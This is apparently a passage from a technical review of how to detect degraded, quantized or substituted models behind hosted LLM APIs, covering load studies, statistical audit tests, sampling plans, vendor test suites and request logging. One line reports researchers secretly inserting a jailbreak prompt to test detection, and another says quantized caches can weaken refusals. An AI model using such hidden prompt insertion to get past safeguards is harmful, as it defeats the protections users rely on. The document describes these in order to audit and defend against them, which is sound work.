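Two smaller studies measured both speed and quality. In *SoccerRAG* (2024), Strand, Gautam and colleagues built a system that answers questions about football matches using OpenAI's models. They ran batches of ten questions, each asked five times, during and outside US working hours. At peak times the system took 22.56% longer with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 46.5% longer with GPT-4 Turbo. They found no significant fall in how reliably it gave the same correct answer. But with 50 answers per batch, even a drop from 80% to 65% correct could have been due to chance.

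*Agents of Discovery* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 repeatedly on one task over five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because load was lower, while average quality was fairly stable. Those averages include only successful runs, so they would not reveal any failures caused by load. Five runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday, which the paper treats as normal variation.

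Both studies suggest that quality fell less than speed at busy times, if it fell at all. We would expect this if the provider queued requests without changing the model, but neither study could have detected a quality drop of a few points.

Anthropic's denials don't make up for the missing measurements, although InfoQ (2025) reported as fact that heavy load had caused none of the company's 2025 faults. SoccerRAG, *Agents of Discovery* and the periodicity study didn't test Claude, so they can't confirm or contradict the denials.

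### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

In autumn 2025, more and more users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, reported that it had got worse. OpenAI saw no sign of this in its own use of Codex or in its main product statistics, but it assigned a team to investigate. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes the team's work and findings.

OpenAI moved its employees onto the same setup as its customers and removed more than 60 feature switches. It also changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

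The team found no single large fault, but it did find several smaller problems:

- Some older hardware performed slightly worse in evaluations. OpenAI took it out of service.
- When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. Users were triggering this more often, and evaluations confirmed that each further round made the model less accurate.
- A bug in how Codex restricts the choice of the next token sometimes made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence. OpenAI thinks it affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

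The team also came close to testing for load when it built statistical models to predict, hour by hour, whether users kept using Codex, from factors including hardware, server cluster and time of day. OpenAI reports that these models somewhat supported the hardware finding, but it gives no result for time of day. The omission is weak evidence against a large daily effect. Retention is also a crude measure of quality, since people may keep using a tool that has got slightly worse or leave because it is slow.

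The hardware finding shows how load could lower quality without anyone intending it. If a provider uses its older machines mainly when the newer ones are full, users will get worse answers at busy times. OpenAI does not say whether it used the older hardware this way.

The investigation also missed a slowdown that a user traced, in January 2026, to a security feature in the Codex program that runs on customers' own computers. According to johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the feature removed settings that some mathematical software needs to find its fast libraries. In one test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71. The fault had been in released versions since October 1, a month before OpenAI published its findings. It affected only certain setups and didn't involve the model or OpenAI's servers, but to a user it would have felt like Codex getting worse.

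### What user complaints are worth

Complaints are weak evidence of a decline because satisfied users seldom post, and those who complain do not repeat the same task under the same conditions. Complaints can also rise because a product has more users or because people give it harder work. OpenAI found that users were connecting Codex to more outside tools over time, and recommends simpler setups for the best performance.

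Users also report different problems as a single decline. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, they describe hangs, a suspected outage and poor work on small tasks. This matters especially for claims about busy hours, because load makes services slower, and people may be less forgiving of a mediocre answer after a long wait. Complaints could therefore rise and fall with daily traffic even if the answers did not change.

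Twice at Anthropic, in summer 2025 and spring 2026, user complaints pointed to real faults before the company's own evaluations did. Anthropic began looking into the second set of reports in early March 2026 but found them hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. Users send far more requests than evaluators do, in long sessions and through the complete product, so they run into faults that benchmarks miss.

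These two cases don't show how often complaints are right. No fault came to light after the 2024 complaints about Claude 3, and nobody has counted how many other waves of complaints ended the same way. Companies are also more likely to publish a detailed report when they have found a fault.

Specific complaints deserve more weight than general ones, because a user who gets Thai characters in an English answer has found a fault, while one who says the model "feels lazy" may just be in a bad mood. Even a correct complaint is poor evidence about the cause, because users can't see inside the service. Complaints are still a good reason to start measuring, and OpenAI has made them more useful by changing its feedback command to link each one to a machine and a time.

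### An experiment that could settle it

Outsiders can't control how busy a provider is, but they can sometimes pay for faster service. OpenAI sells priority processing, and *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) reports that priority processing reduced both the average delay and the variation in delay over three days. A tester could therefore randomly assign each request to the standard or the priority service. Both groups of requests would go to the same named model during the same hours, but their waits would differ.

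If load lowers quality only on the standard service, its scores should fall behind the priority service's at busy times and catch up when traffic drops. A constant gap would suggest a fixed difference, such as different hardware for priority customers. The tester should also compare busy and quiet periods within each service, because the provider might degrade both together.

Time of day is a poor measure of load, as the Bing data showed. Evaluators can get a better, though still rough, estimate by sending the same short probe request just before each group of questions and measuring the delay before the first token and the speed of the tokens that follow. These measurements should come from the probe rather than the test questions, because hard questions take longer to answer even on an idle machine.

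Speed data, which is half of what is needed, already exists for some services. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, continuously measured the speed of hosted open models during the last quarter of 2025. They found that speed varied more between hosts than listed prices did, but they did not test whether the answers were equally good. Adding graded questions to this kind of monitoring would be fairly simple.

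The questions should include long reasoning problems, long documents and borderline requests that test refusals, because most losses in quality wouldn't show up on short, easy questions. The tester should send each question at both busy and quiet times, in a new conversation, to a dated version of the model. The tester should also record the length of every answer, and count errors and refused requests separately from wrong answers.

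The number of answers depends on how small a fall the tester wants to detect. These figures assume that the model gets about 60% right, that the false-alarm rate is 5%, and that the test has 80% power, meaning it catches a real fall of that size four times out of five:

| Fall in accuracy | Answers needed at busy times | Answers needed at quiet times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2 points | 9,400 | 9,400 |
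| 1 point | 38,000 | 38,000 |

Using the same questions in both periods should reduce these numbers somewhat. The tester should also choose one main comparison in advance, such as the busiest fifth of the probe readings against the quietest fifth, to avoid the problem of testing 88 frequencies. The test should run for at least four weeks, so that the effect of one new release isn't mistaken for an effect of traffic.

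A tester could add the control that Tschisgale and Wulff lacked by also running a model on their own server. They could set its load by sending background requests alongside the scored ones, as Barazandeh and colleagues did. If the local model's completed answers also got worse under load, the serving software or the grading might be the cause, and the tester could look for the problem directly. If those answers stayed the same while the commercial service's scores fell in every busy period and recovered afterwards, load would be the most plausible explanation for the drop.

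With 9,400 answers in each group, finding no difference would mean that quality probably did not fall by much more than two points for that model and those questions during those weeks.

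## Testing an endpoint from its answers

Measuring whether answers get worse takes thousands of graded questions, but detecting that an endpoint's answers differ from a reference model's can take a few hundred requests, which often cost only cents. Researchers have built several statistical tests to detect such differences. The tests detect a different model well but mild quantization poorly, and changes that come and go with load are even harder to detect.

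### Why one answer or one score rarely settles it

At normal settings, a model picks its words at random, so each prompt has a distribution of possible answers. A tester collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and the reference, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an unchanged endpoint, and its power is how often it flags a changed one.

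A single answer could usually have come from many models. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models 30 times each for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while GPT-4o gave a mix of 42, 37 and 57. One 42 could have come from either model, but 30 in a row would practically rule out GPT-4o.

Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. A line in the system prompt often made a model claim to be a different one.

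A benchmark score is more informative, but it reduces every answer to right or wrong. Gao and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on a coding test. One wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense ending in rows of exclamation marks, yet their scores were close. They also point out that benchmarks usually have the model take its most probable token at every step, so the score gives little information about the rest of the distribution, which users sample from.

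### Counting matching words

Gao and colleagues' test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. It needs a way to score how similar two texts are. Their choice, the Hamming kernel *k*, counts the positions at which both texts have the same token. If *y* and *y′* are two reference answers to a prompt, and *z* and *z′* two answers from the endpoint, then:

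$$\mathrm{MMD}=E[k(y,y')]+E[k(z,z')]-2\,E[k(y,z)]$$

Suppose we prompt the reference model and the endpoint for a colour and an animal. The reference model returns "red fox" half the time and "blue fox" half the time, while the endpoint returns "red fox" 90% of the time and "blue fox" 10%. On average, two reference answers match in 1.5 positions, two endpoint answers match in 1.82, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match in 1.5. The MMD is 1.5 + 1.82 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.32. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

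Real samples never give exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large a value chance alone produces. One way to find out is to repeatedly mix the two sets of answers, split them at random and recalculate the value. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the original value, the test flags the endpoint.

The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss changes in how words are combined. If the reference returned "red fox" and "blue owl" equally often, and the endpoint returned "red owl" and "blue fox" equally often, the MMD would be zero even though the two never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the kernel needs few samples and the changes they care about do alter individual positions.

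They used 25 prompts, each the opening of a Wikipedia passage, and 10 answers per prompt. The median power against quantized and watermarked models was 77.4%. That was with access to the tokens. Commercial endpoints often return only text, so the test has to compare characters, which weakens it. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reference and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test caught these substitutes:

| Substitute | Power |
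|---|---|
| An unrelated model (OLMo 7B or GPT-4o mini) | 100% |
| The same model in 4 bits (nf4) | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| The same model with a watermark | 32% |
| The same model in 8 bits | 7% |

A test that flagged endpoints at random would catch the 8-bit model 5% of the time, so 7% is close to useless.

MMD is also poor at detecting a provider that sends only some requests to another model, because the distance is proportional to the square of the substituted share. If the endpoint in the example gave its skewed answers to 10% of requests and unskewed answers to the rest, the MMD would fall from 0.32 to 0.0032.

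### Ranking each answer against a hundred others

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint once and runs it 100 times on a local copy of the model. The local copy then scores all 101 answers by how far down its list of likely next tokens each of the answer's tokens appeared. The endpoint's answer gets a rank *r* between 0 and 1, which is the share of local answers with a lower score, with ties broken at random.

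If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same pool, so over many prompts the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are. With *n* prompts and the ranks sorted from lowest to highest:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\Bigr)^2+\frac{1}{12\,n}$$

Ranks of 0.12, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.88 are spread almost evenly and give a test statistic of 0.02. Ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the threshold of roughly 0.46 for a 5% false-alarm rate. In the second case, the endpoint keeps producing words to which the real model assigns low probability.

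Zhu and colleagues measured power at every substituted share from 0 to 100% and took the average. With 100 requests per audit, these were the results for quantized substitutes:

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
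| Gemma 2 9B, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test did somewhat better than MMD at 4 bits, and neither test was useful at 8 bits. Both did much better when the researchers secretly added a jailbreak prompt, averaging at least 0.86 for the rank test and 0.75 for MMD.

The rank test's other advantage is that its requests look like normal traffic, because they are ordinary user questions, each sent once. However, the tester must have the model's weights and generate 10,000 answers locally for 100 requests.

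### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Bruckner's test works with short answers and doesn't require access to the model's weights. It involves prompting a model for random or favourite numbers, colours, animals, cities and the like in four languages, 40 combinations in all, and recording how often each answer comes up. These frequencies form a fingerprint. The test compares two fingerprints using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

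Bruckner collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models for $34.44. The fingerprints of two halves of one model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, while those of different models were typically 0.46 apart. The tester has to choose how large a distance counts as suspicious. With the threshold set so that false alarms and misses were equally common, both rates were 7.3% using all 40 combinations. Using only eight takes about 120 requests and raised both rates to 10.6%.

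Those error rates are low enough for a first check but too high to settle whether an endpoint has changed. Someone who checked 1,000 honest endpoints at the 7.3% setting would wrongly flag about 73. The "changed" endpoints in the trial were entirely different models, so the 7.3% figure doesn't measure errors on quantized copies of the right one. Errors became more common when the reference came from a different host, because the same model at two hosts was typically 0.23 apart. Bruckner also left out models whose reasoning can't be switched off, since their answers follow hidden text of unknown length.

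Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turn the idea into a test with a set false-alarm rate, called distributional fingerprint auditing. They ask the endpoint five multiple-choice questions, such as picking a letter or a colour from a list, 50 times each on average. Each question gets its own p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the endpoint were honest. The Cauchy combination test then merges them. In its standard form with equal weights, it averages a transformed version of the *J* p-values:

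$$T=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\bigl((0.5-p_j)\,\pi\bigr),\qquad p=\frac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

The transformation gives very small p-values heavy weight. If four questions give p-values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which are no evidence of a difference, and a fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is 0.005 and the test flags the endpoint. This suits fingerprints, because two models may usually pick the same colours and numbers but different letters. Miao and colleagues report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, in which the substitute answered every request.

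### When only some requests go to another model

A provider that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model leaves 90% of the answers unchanged. Averages hardly differ, so a test has to look for individual answers that the real model would almost never give.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces a test called IRIS, which prompts an endpoint for short random strings, such as 16 zeros and ones. Models are bad at producing random strings, and each model has its own biases. A classifier trained on labelled samples scores how untypical a string is of the advertised model. A score above a set threshold counts as a sign that the endpoint may not be serving that model.

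Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, and q the share of the substitute's answers that are tells. Each request then has a chance of at least εq of producing one. The chance that *m* requests produce none is at most (1 − εq)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is less than *e* to the power −εq*m*. Setting this equal to the miss rate δ that the tester will tolerate gives the number of requests needed:

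$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\,q}$$

If a substitute model answers 10% of requests and 20% of its answers reveal the substitution, a tester needs about 150 requests, or 3.0 / (0.1 × 0.2), to keep the chance of missing it to 5%.

The formula assumes that a single tell is enough to flag the endpoint, so an honest endpoint must almost never produce one. To keep false alarms below 5% over 150 requests, the honest tell rate has to be below 1 in 3,000. Proving that takes about 9,000 reference answers without a single tell. If honest answers are tells 5% of the time, the tester has to compare rates instead, 6.5% against 5%, and needs far more requests:

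| Share substituted | Honest answers almost never tells | Honest answers tells 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 2,600 |
| 5% | 300 | 9,800 |

Halving the substituted share doubles the first budget and roughly quadruples the second.

The IRIS trials on commercial models used 80 requests and compared rates. When 30% of traffic was substituted, average power was 0.85 and the false-alarm rate was 1.7%. Power fell to 0.67 at 20% substitution and 0.30 at 10%. These averages exclude 54 of the 272 pairings of advertised and substitute models, many of them close relatives, because their answers were too similar. In a separate check, Zhang and colleagues had IRIS calculate the number of requests for a target power of 90%. Only 18% of the pairings reached that target, because each had only about 33 answers for calibration. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the number of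 requests needed grows than for guaranteeing that a test will reach its target power.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that comparing hosts with one fixed reference would make many honest ones appear dishonest. Honest hosts run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and default prompts.

API-TAIL requires the weights. It runs each answer through a local copy of the model and adds up the surprisal of its tokens, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave each one. It then subtracts the total the model would expect for text of its own, and divides by the standard deviation:

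$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here *s* is the surprisal of a token, *H* its expected value and σ² its variance. If the expected total surprisal under the model is 40, with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a total of 58 would score 3.6.

A higher temperature makes all the answers a little more surprising, while a substitute model makes a few of them very surprising. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature at which the scores average zero, which removes most of the shift that all the answers share, and counts the answers that still score above 3. It sets a limit on that count by repeating the procedure on answers generated locally under 16 to 19 legitimate settings and using the most lenient of the resulting limits. The limits used came to between five and eight answers out of 200.

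Mei and colleagues tested API-TAIL on 26 honest endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at every endpoint. To measure how often the test detects substitution, they mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the advertised model. With 10% of answers substituted and 200 requests, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. API-TAIL detected it 33% and 42% of the time on short answers from two sources, and almost never on long answers from the developer's own platform.

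Mei and colleagues adapted MMD and the rank test to tolerate the same range of settings, and neither adapted test ever detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. The researchers had a stake in this result, but it is consistent with how little a 10% substitution changes the overall distribution of answers.

The tests differ most in what the tester must have to compare with:

| Test | Source | Reference needed | Requests per audit | Cost of requests |
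|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | 250 | Under $1 |
| Rank test | Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 100 | Not given |
| One-word fingerprint | Bruckner | A trusted endpoint | 120 to 240 | A few cents at most |
| Distributional fingerprint auditing | Miao and colleagues | A trusted endpoint | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 |
| IRIS | Zhang and colleagues | A trusted endpoint and likely substitutes | 80 in the main trial | Not given |
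| API-TAIL | Mei and colleagues | Weights | 200 | $0.007 to $0.155, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a GPU |

### Settings that look like substitution

All these tests detect differences in text, which a provider can cause without changing the model. Miao and colleagues found that, for some models, even a minor change to the system prompt or sampling settings made their test flag the endpoint. In audits of a host that openly adds its own system prompt, API-TAIL flagged the host 79% of the time with short answers and 99% with long ones. API-TAIL also flagged the endpoint of Qwen's own developer 27% of the time when Mei and colleagues left repetition and presence penalties out of the legitimate settings.

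A trivial difference can cause a flag. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, MMD flagged one host of Mistral 7B every time, apparently because that host dropped the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the flag rate fell to 21%.

Whether these are false alarms depends on what the tester wants to know. A customer who suspects fraud can ignore a stray space or a default prompt, but an evaluator checking whether a published score still applies needs to know about the prompt, because it is part of the served configuration. A test designed to ignore such changes is therefore unsuitable for the evaluator.

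Zhang and colleagues treat reasoning effort as outside IRIS's scope, since customers can see how many tokens they pay for. But switching one model between minimal and high effort set off IRIS in 61% of audits, compared with 8% for a small change in temperature. An IRIS alarm could therefore mean a different model or the same model at lower effort, and the tester would have to check the token counts to find out which.

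### Mild quantization

MMD and the rank test did little better than chance at telling 8-bit models from the originals. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to do this, using 10,000 answers per version. The classifiers' accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%.

Four-bit models are generally easier to detect, but API-TAIL flagged almost none of the short answers from hosts that used 4-bit floating-point weights. With long answers, it flagged some of the Gemma hosts up to 53% of the time, though several of these hosts also ignored the requested temperature, which may have caused the flags.

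IRIS did best with its string of 16 zeros and ones. When a 4-bit Qwen3 model replaced the 16-bit one, the tell rate was 35% for the version with 0.6 billion weights, 74% for 1.7 billion and 100% for 4 billion. The swap was easier to detect in larger models, although Zhou and colleagues found that larger models lose less accuracy at 4 bits. How easily a test detects a change is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the change does.

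Failing to detect 8-bit models can matter even though they usually score about the same as the originals, because some models refuse fewer harmful requests with an 8-bit KV cache. Nobody has shown that random strings or Wikipedia passages would reveal this change, so someone worried about refusals should send requests that test them.

### Closed models and missing references

The developer's own endpoint is the only official reference for a closed model. A tester can use it to check a reseller, but the reference changes whenever the developer changes the model.

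Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones instead. This reveals a change if the tester saved answers before it happened, but it can't show whether those answers came from the evaluated configuration. An outside evaluator with early access could partly solve this by saving a few thousand answers to fingerprint questions on the day of the evaluation. Testers could later compare the public endpoint's answers with these, even if the developer never released the weights.

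A tester can look for load-dependent degradation without an outside reference by comparing an endpoint's answers at busy times with its answers at quiet times. A static difference affects both sets of answers equally, so it cancels out.

### Providers that treat auditors differently

Every test here assumes that the provider handles the tester's requests like anyone else's. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider might recognize an audit and answer it with the genuine model, while giving other customers a cheaper one. A passing result would then apply only to the audit. Ordinary-looking questions make an audit harder to recognize, but Zhu and colleagues never tested whether their prompts would go unnoticed. No test based on text alone can rule out this deception, which is one reason Cai and colleagues recommend hardware that can prove which model it is running.

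### A state that is active 1% of the time

Cai and colleagues mention that a provider might substitute models to balance load, by redirecting requests from a busy version of a model to a less busy one. Miao and colleagues also list system load among the things that routing may depend on. Neither paper gives an example of this happening. Most of the tests above would probably miss such a substitution, because they take all their samples within a short time and rely on the endpoint behaving the same throughout.

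Suppose a degraded state is active 1% of the time, and a tester checks the endpoint at 24 random moments. The chance that at least one check falls within that state is:

$$1-0.99^{24}\approx 21\%$$

It takes 299 checks to raise the chance of encountering the state at least once to 95%. The test must also recognize the state when it occurs. If a full audit of 200 requests has 80% power, a tester who runs each audit at a random moment needs 373 audits, or about 75,000 requests, for a 95% chance of detecting the state.

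It also matters how the 1%, about 100 minutes a week, is distributed. If it comes as one block every Tuesday afternoon, hourly checks on a single day chosen at random have only about a one in seven chance of finding it, while hourly checks for a whole week are certain to find it. If the 1% consists of spikes lasting a few seconds, a regular schedule has no such advantage, and only the number of separate checks matters.

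Checking an endpoint more often works better than sending more requests at each check. Zhang and colleagues simulated 80 requests to an endpoint that sent 30% of its traffic to a weaker model. IRIS detected this every time when the router chose separately for each request, but only 77% of the time when the router switched in blocks of about 16 requests, because the 80 requests then amounted to about five independent samples. Block switching harmed the estimate of how much traffic was affected even more, and the estimate's 95% confidence interval contained the true share in only 35% of the simulations.

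Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour for a week, will flag an honest endpoint about eight times. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sequential test, which adds up evidence as answers arrive and has the same false-alarm rate however often the tester checks. It caught 30% substitution after an average of 28 requests for one substitute and 68 for another, and flagged under 0.5% of honest streams. This works for steady substitution, but if the endpoint changes for only one hour in 100, the evidence from the other 99 hours would outweigh the evidence from that one.

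### A sampling plan

Before testing the answers, the tester needs to separate out those that probably came from a busy system. The previous section's short timing request, which measures the delay before the first token, can roughly identify them. Separating them reduces the number of answers the test needs.

Suppose 20% of answers in the degraded state are tells, compared with 5% otherwise, and the tester accepts a 5% chance each of a false alarm and a miss. If the tester pools all answers, 1% of them come from the degraded state. If the slowest 5% of checks include every degraded one, 20% of the answers in that slow group come from the degraded state.

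| Answers tested | Share from the degraded state | Tell rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1% | 5.15% | 230,000 |
| Those from the slowest 5% of checks | 20% | 8% | 720 |

The second figure should be somewhat higher in practice, since answers from the same check tend to be good or bad together.

A plan that collects enough answers could look like this:

- Visit the endpoint once in each of the 168 hours of the week, at a random minute, from each of three regions, for four weeks. That makes 2,016 visits, of which about 20 should meet a state that is active 1% of the time.
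- At each visit, send the timing request, then ten fingerprint questions in separate conversations. Record the region, the time, the model name returned, the token counts and any errors.
- Decide in advance to compare the slowest 5% of visits in each region, about 100 in all, with the rest.

The slow group would contain about 1,000 answers, enough for the example. The regions matter because requests from different places may reach different data centres, and one can be overloaded while the others are idle, as happened at Bing. At the average price Bruckner paid, the plan would cost a little over two dollars, but a leading model would cost more.

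Delay can mislead the tester, because systems switch to a mode that uses less compute in order to keep answers fast. A system that does this well might respond at normal speed while it is degraded. MorphServe, the research system that moves layers to 4 bits under load, shortened delays considerably. The tester should therefore choose a second comparison in advance, such as weekday working hours in the provider's main market against nights and weekends, and use a stricter threshold for each comparison. Comparing slow and fast visits from the same week keeps the tester from mistaking a new version for an effect of load.

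One-word answers won't reveal shortened reasoning or a trimmed conversation history, so some visits should also include a hard problem and a question about a long document.

If the slow visits stand out, the tester should repeat the comparison on another four weeks of data, using the same definition of slow. A fingerprint doesn't measure whether the answers got worse, so during those weeks the tester should also send graded questions whenever the timing request comes back slow.

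## Verification with the provider's cooperation

Tests that use only an endpoint's answers can rarely detect an 8-bit model or a change that lasts a few minutes. An auditor can do much better with help from the model's developer or host. That help can range from a published set of test questions to a mathematical proof attached to an answer.

### Test suites for hosts

A developer that releases a model's weights knows how the model should behave, so it can publish tests for the companies that host it. Moonshot AI began doing this in 2025 because its Kimi K2 model performed unevenly across hosts. Moonshot's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the tests as a way to choose a host by performance as well as cost and speed. The tests focused on tool calls, in which the model has a program run a search or another function.

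The suite sends a host fixed prompts and compares its tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API. The main score is F1, according to EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit that includes a 2,000-prompt version of the suite. F1 combines the share of the host's tool calls that match the official ones with the share of official calls that the host reproduces. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that some hosts were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference.

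vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows what such a gap can consist of. An engineer ran the suite's 4,000 requests on standard vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's API. vLLM was leaving out the marker that tells the model to start its turn. It also inserted stray code where an earlier message was empty, and rejected some usable calls because their labels had an unexpected format. After fixes, the count rose to 1,007 and F1 reached 84%. None of these faults involved precision or load.

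Another 318 calls were still invalid, partly because Moonshot's API does more than run the weights. It blocks calls to tools that the request doesn't offer, and it tidies the labels of earlier calls before the model reads them. Even a host with a perfect copy of the weights could therefore fall short of the official score.

Moonshot later expanded the suite into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it released with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks:

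| Check | Faults it is meant to catch | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | Wrong sampling settings | All tests must pass |
| OCRBench | Broken image input (a five-minute test) | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Errors in preparing images | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Cache bugs and quantization losses in long answers | 98.4 |
| Tool calls | Missing, unneeded or malformed calls | Reference for F1 |
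| SWE-Bench | Failures in long coding tasks | Not published |

The parameter check comes first because wrong sampling settings had caused many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes how the check sends forbidden values, such as a different temperature, and tests whether the host rejects them. The AIME score averages 32 runs of 30 problems, so chance moves it by only about 0.4 points. It can therefore detect much smaller differences than a single run can, but the whole suite takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers.

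Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix faults before release, and it promised a public leaderboard. Other developers have similar tests. EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* covers hosts of three MiniMax models, and Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI added a compatibility test for hosts of gpt-oss.

Even a much smaller test can catch a broken model. Patodiya screened quantized files with 15 programming tasks, which took about 30 seconds per file. All 66 sampled files that passed were functional.

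A pass applies only to the abilities tested and the hours when the test ran. For example, none of Moonshot's six checks measures refusals, and a host that runs the suite on its idle servers learns nothing about busy periods. Because the questions are public, a dishonest host could easily recognize the audit.

### Continuous tests and request logs

A provider can also send graded questions through its own public gateway all day, as Anthropic promised to do after its 2025 faults. These questions pass through the router and cover busy hours, but their average score may barely change when only a few requests go wrong.

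Logging the route makes the same test much sharper. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of the questions right, but only 70% when the router picks the wrong group of servers. The provider knows the normal rate, accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and wants 80% power. It needs this many questions:

| Share misrouted | Using the overall score | Using scores for each server group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.5 million | 14,000 |
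| 16% | 3,900 | 700 |

Anthropic reported these shares for the start and the worst hour of its routing error. If the provider logs routes, it needs only about 110 answers from the faulty group. At the lower share, it has to send about 14,000 questions to get them.

A useful log would record the following for every request:

- the exact model version, and the precision of the weights, activations and KV cache
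- the server, its chip type and its software version
- the reasoning effort that the user requested and the effort that the system applied
- the number of tokens the user sent and the number that reached the model
- the system prompt, the sampling settings and the random seed
- the queue length and the fullness of the cache when the request ran

Only the last item could connect a change to load. Without it, a log can show that precision fell at 2:14 p.m. but not that the servers were full at the time.

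Such a log would settle most disputes if everyone trusted the company that keeps it. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion. A cryptographic commitment partly addresses this. The provider computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the log entry changes, and sends it with the answer. The provider then can't alter the entry without detection, but it could still have written a false one in the first place.

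### Recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor who has the weights can check the log's accuracy by rerunning the model on a sample of logged answers. If the provider and the auditor both used batch-invariant kernels on the same hardware, the results should match exactly. Otherwise, the auditor has to decide whether the differences are small enough to be rounding noise.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the finished text can be processed with prefill alone. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that prefill processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding.

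Random sampling would seem to rule out an exact comparison, but software draws its random numbers from a seed, and an auditor who knows the seed can repeat the draw. vLLM adds a random number *g*, multiplied by the temperature *T*, to each token's logit ℓ and picks the token with the highest total. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, measures how far the provider's token *t* falls below the auditor's choice *a*:

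$$\text{score}=(\ell_a+T g_a)-(\ell_t+T g_t)$$

Suppose the auditor's totals are 5.3 for "Paris", 5.2 for "Lyon" and 2.1 for "Rome". If the provider returned "Paris", the score is 0. "Lyon" scores 0.1, which rounding could explain, but "Rome" scores 3.2, which is much harder to explain that way. The auditor caps extreme scores, then averages them over many tokens.

With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The table shows, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the chance that a batch of tokens from the changed configuration scores higher than a batch from an honest provider, where guessing would give 0.5.

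| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

A single 300-token answer is usually enough to reveal 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues report that a few thousand tokens are enough to reveal 8-bit weights.

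Detecting rare faults requires summarizing the scores differently. In one trial, the software ignored the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and picked at random between the top two. Averaging the scores did not reveal this fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but counting only the most extreme deviations separated faulty from fault-free batches perfectly at 10,000 tokens.

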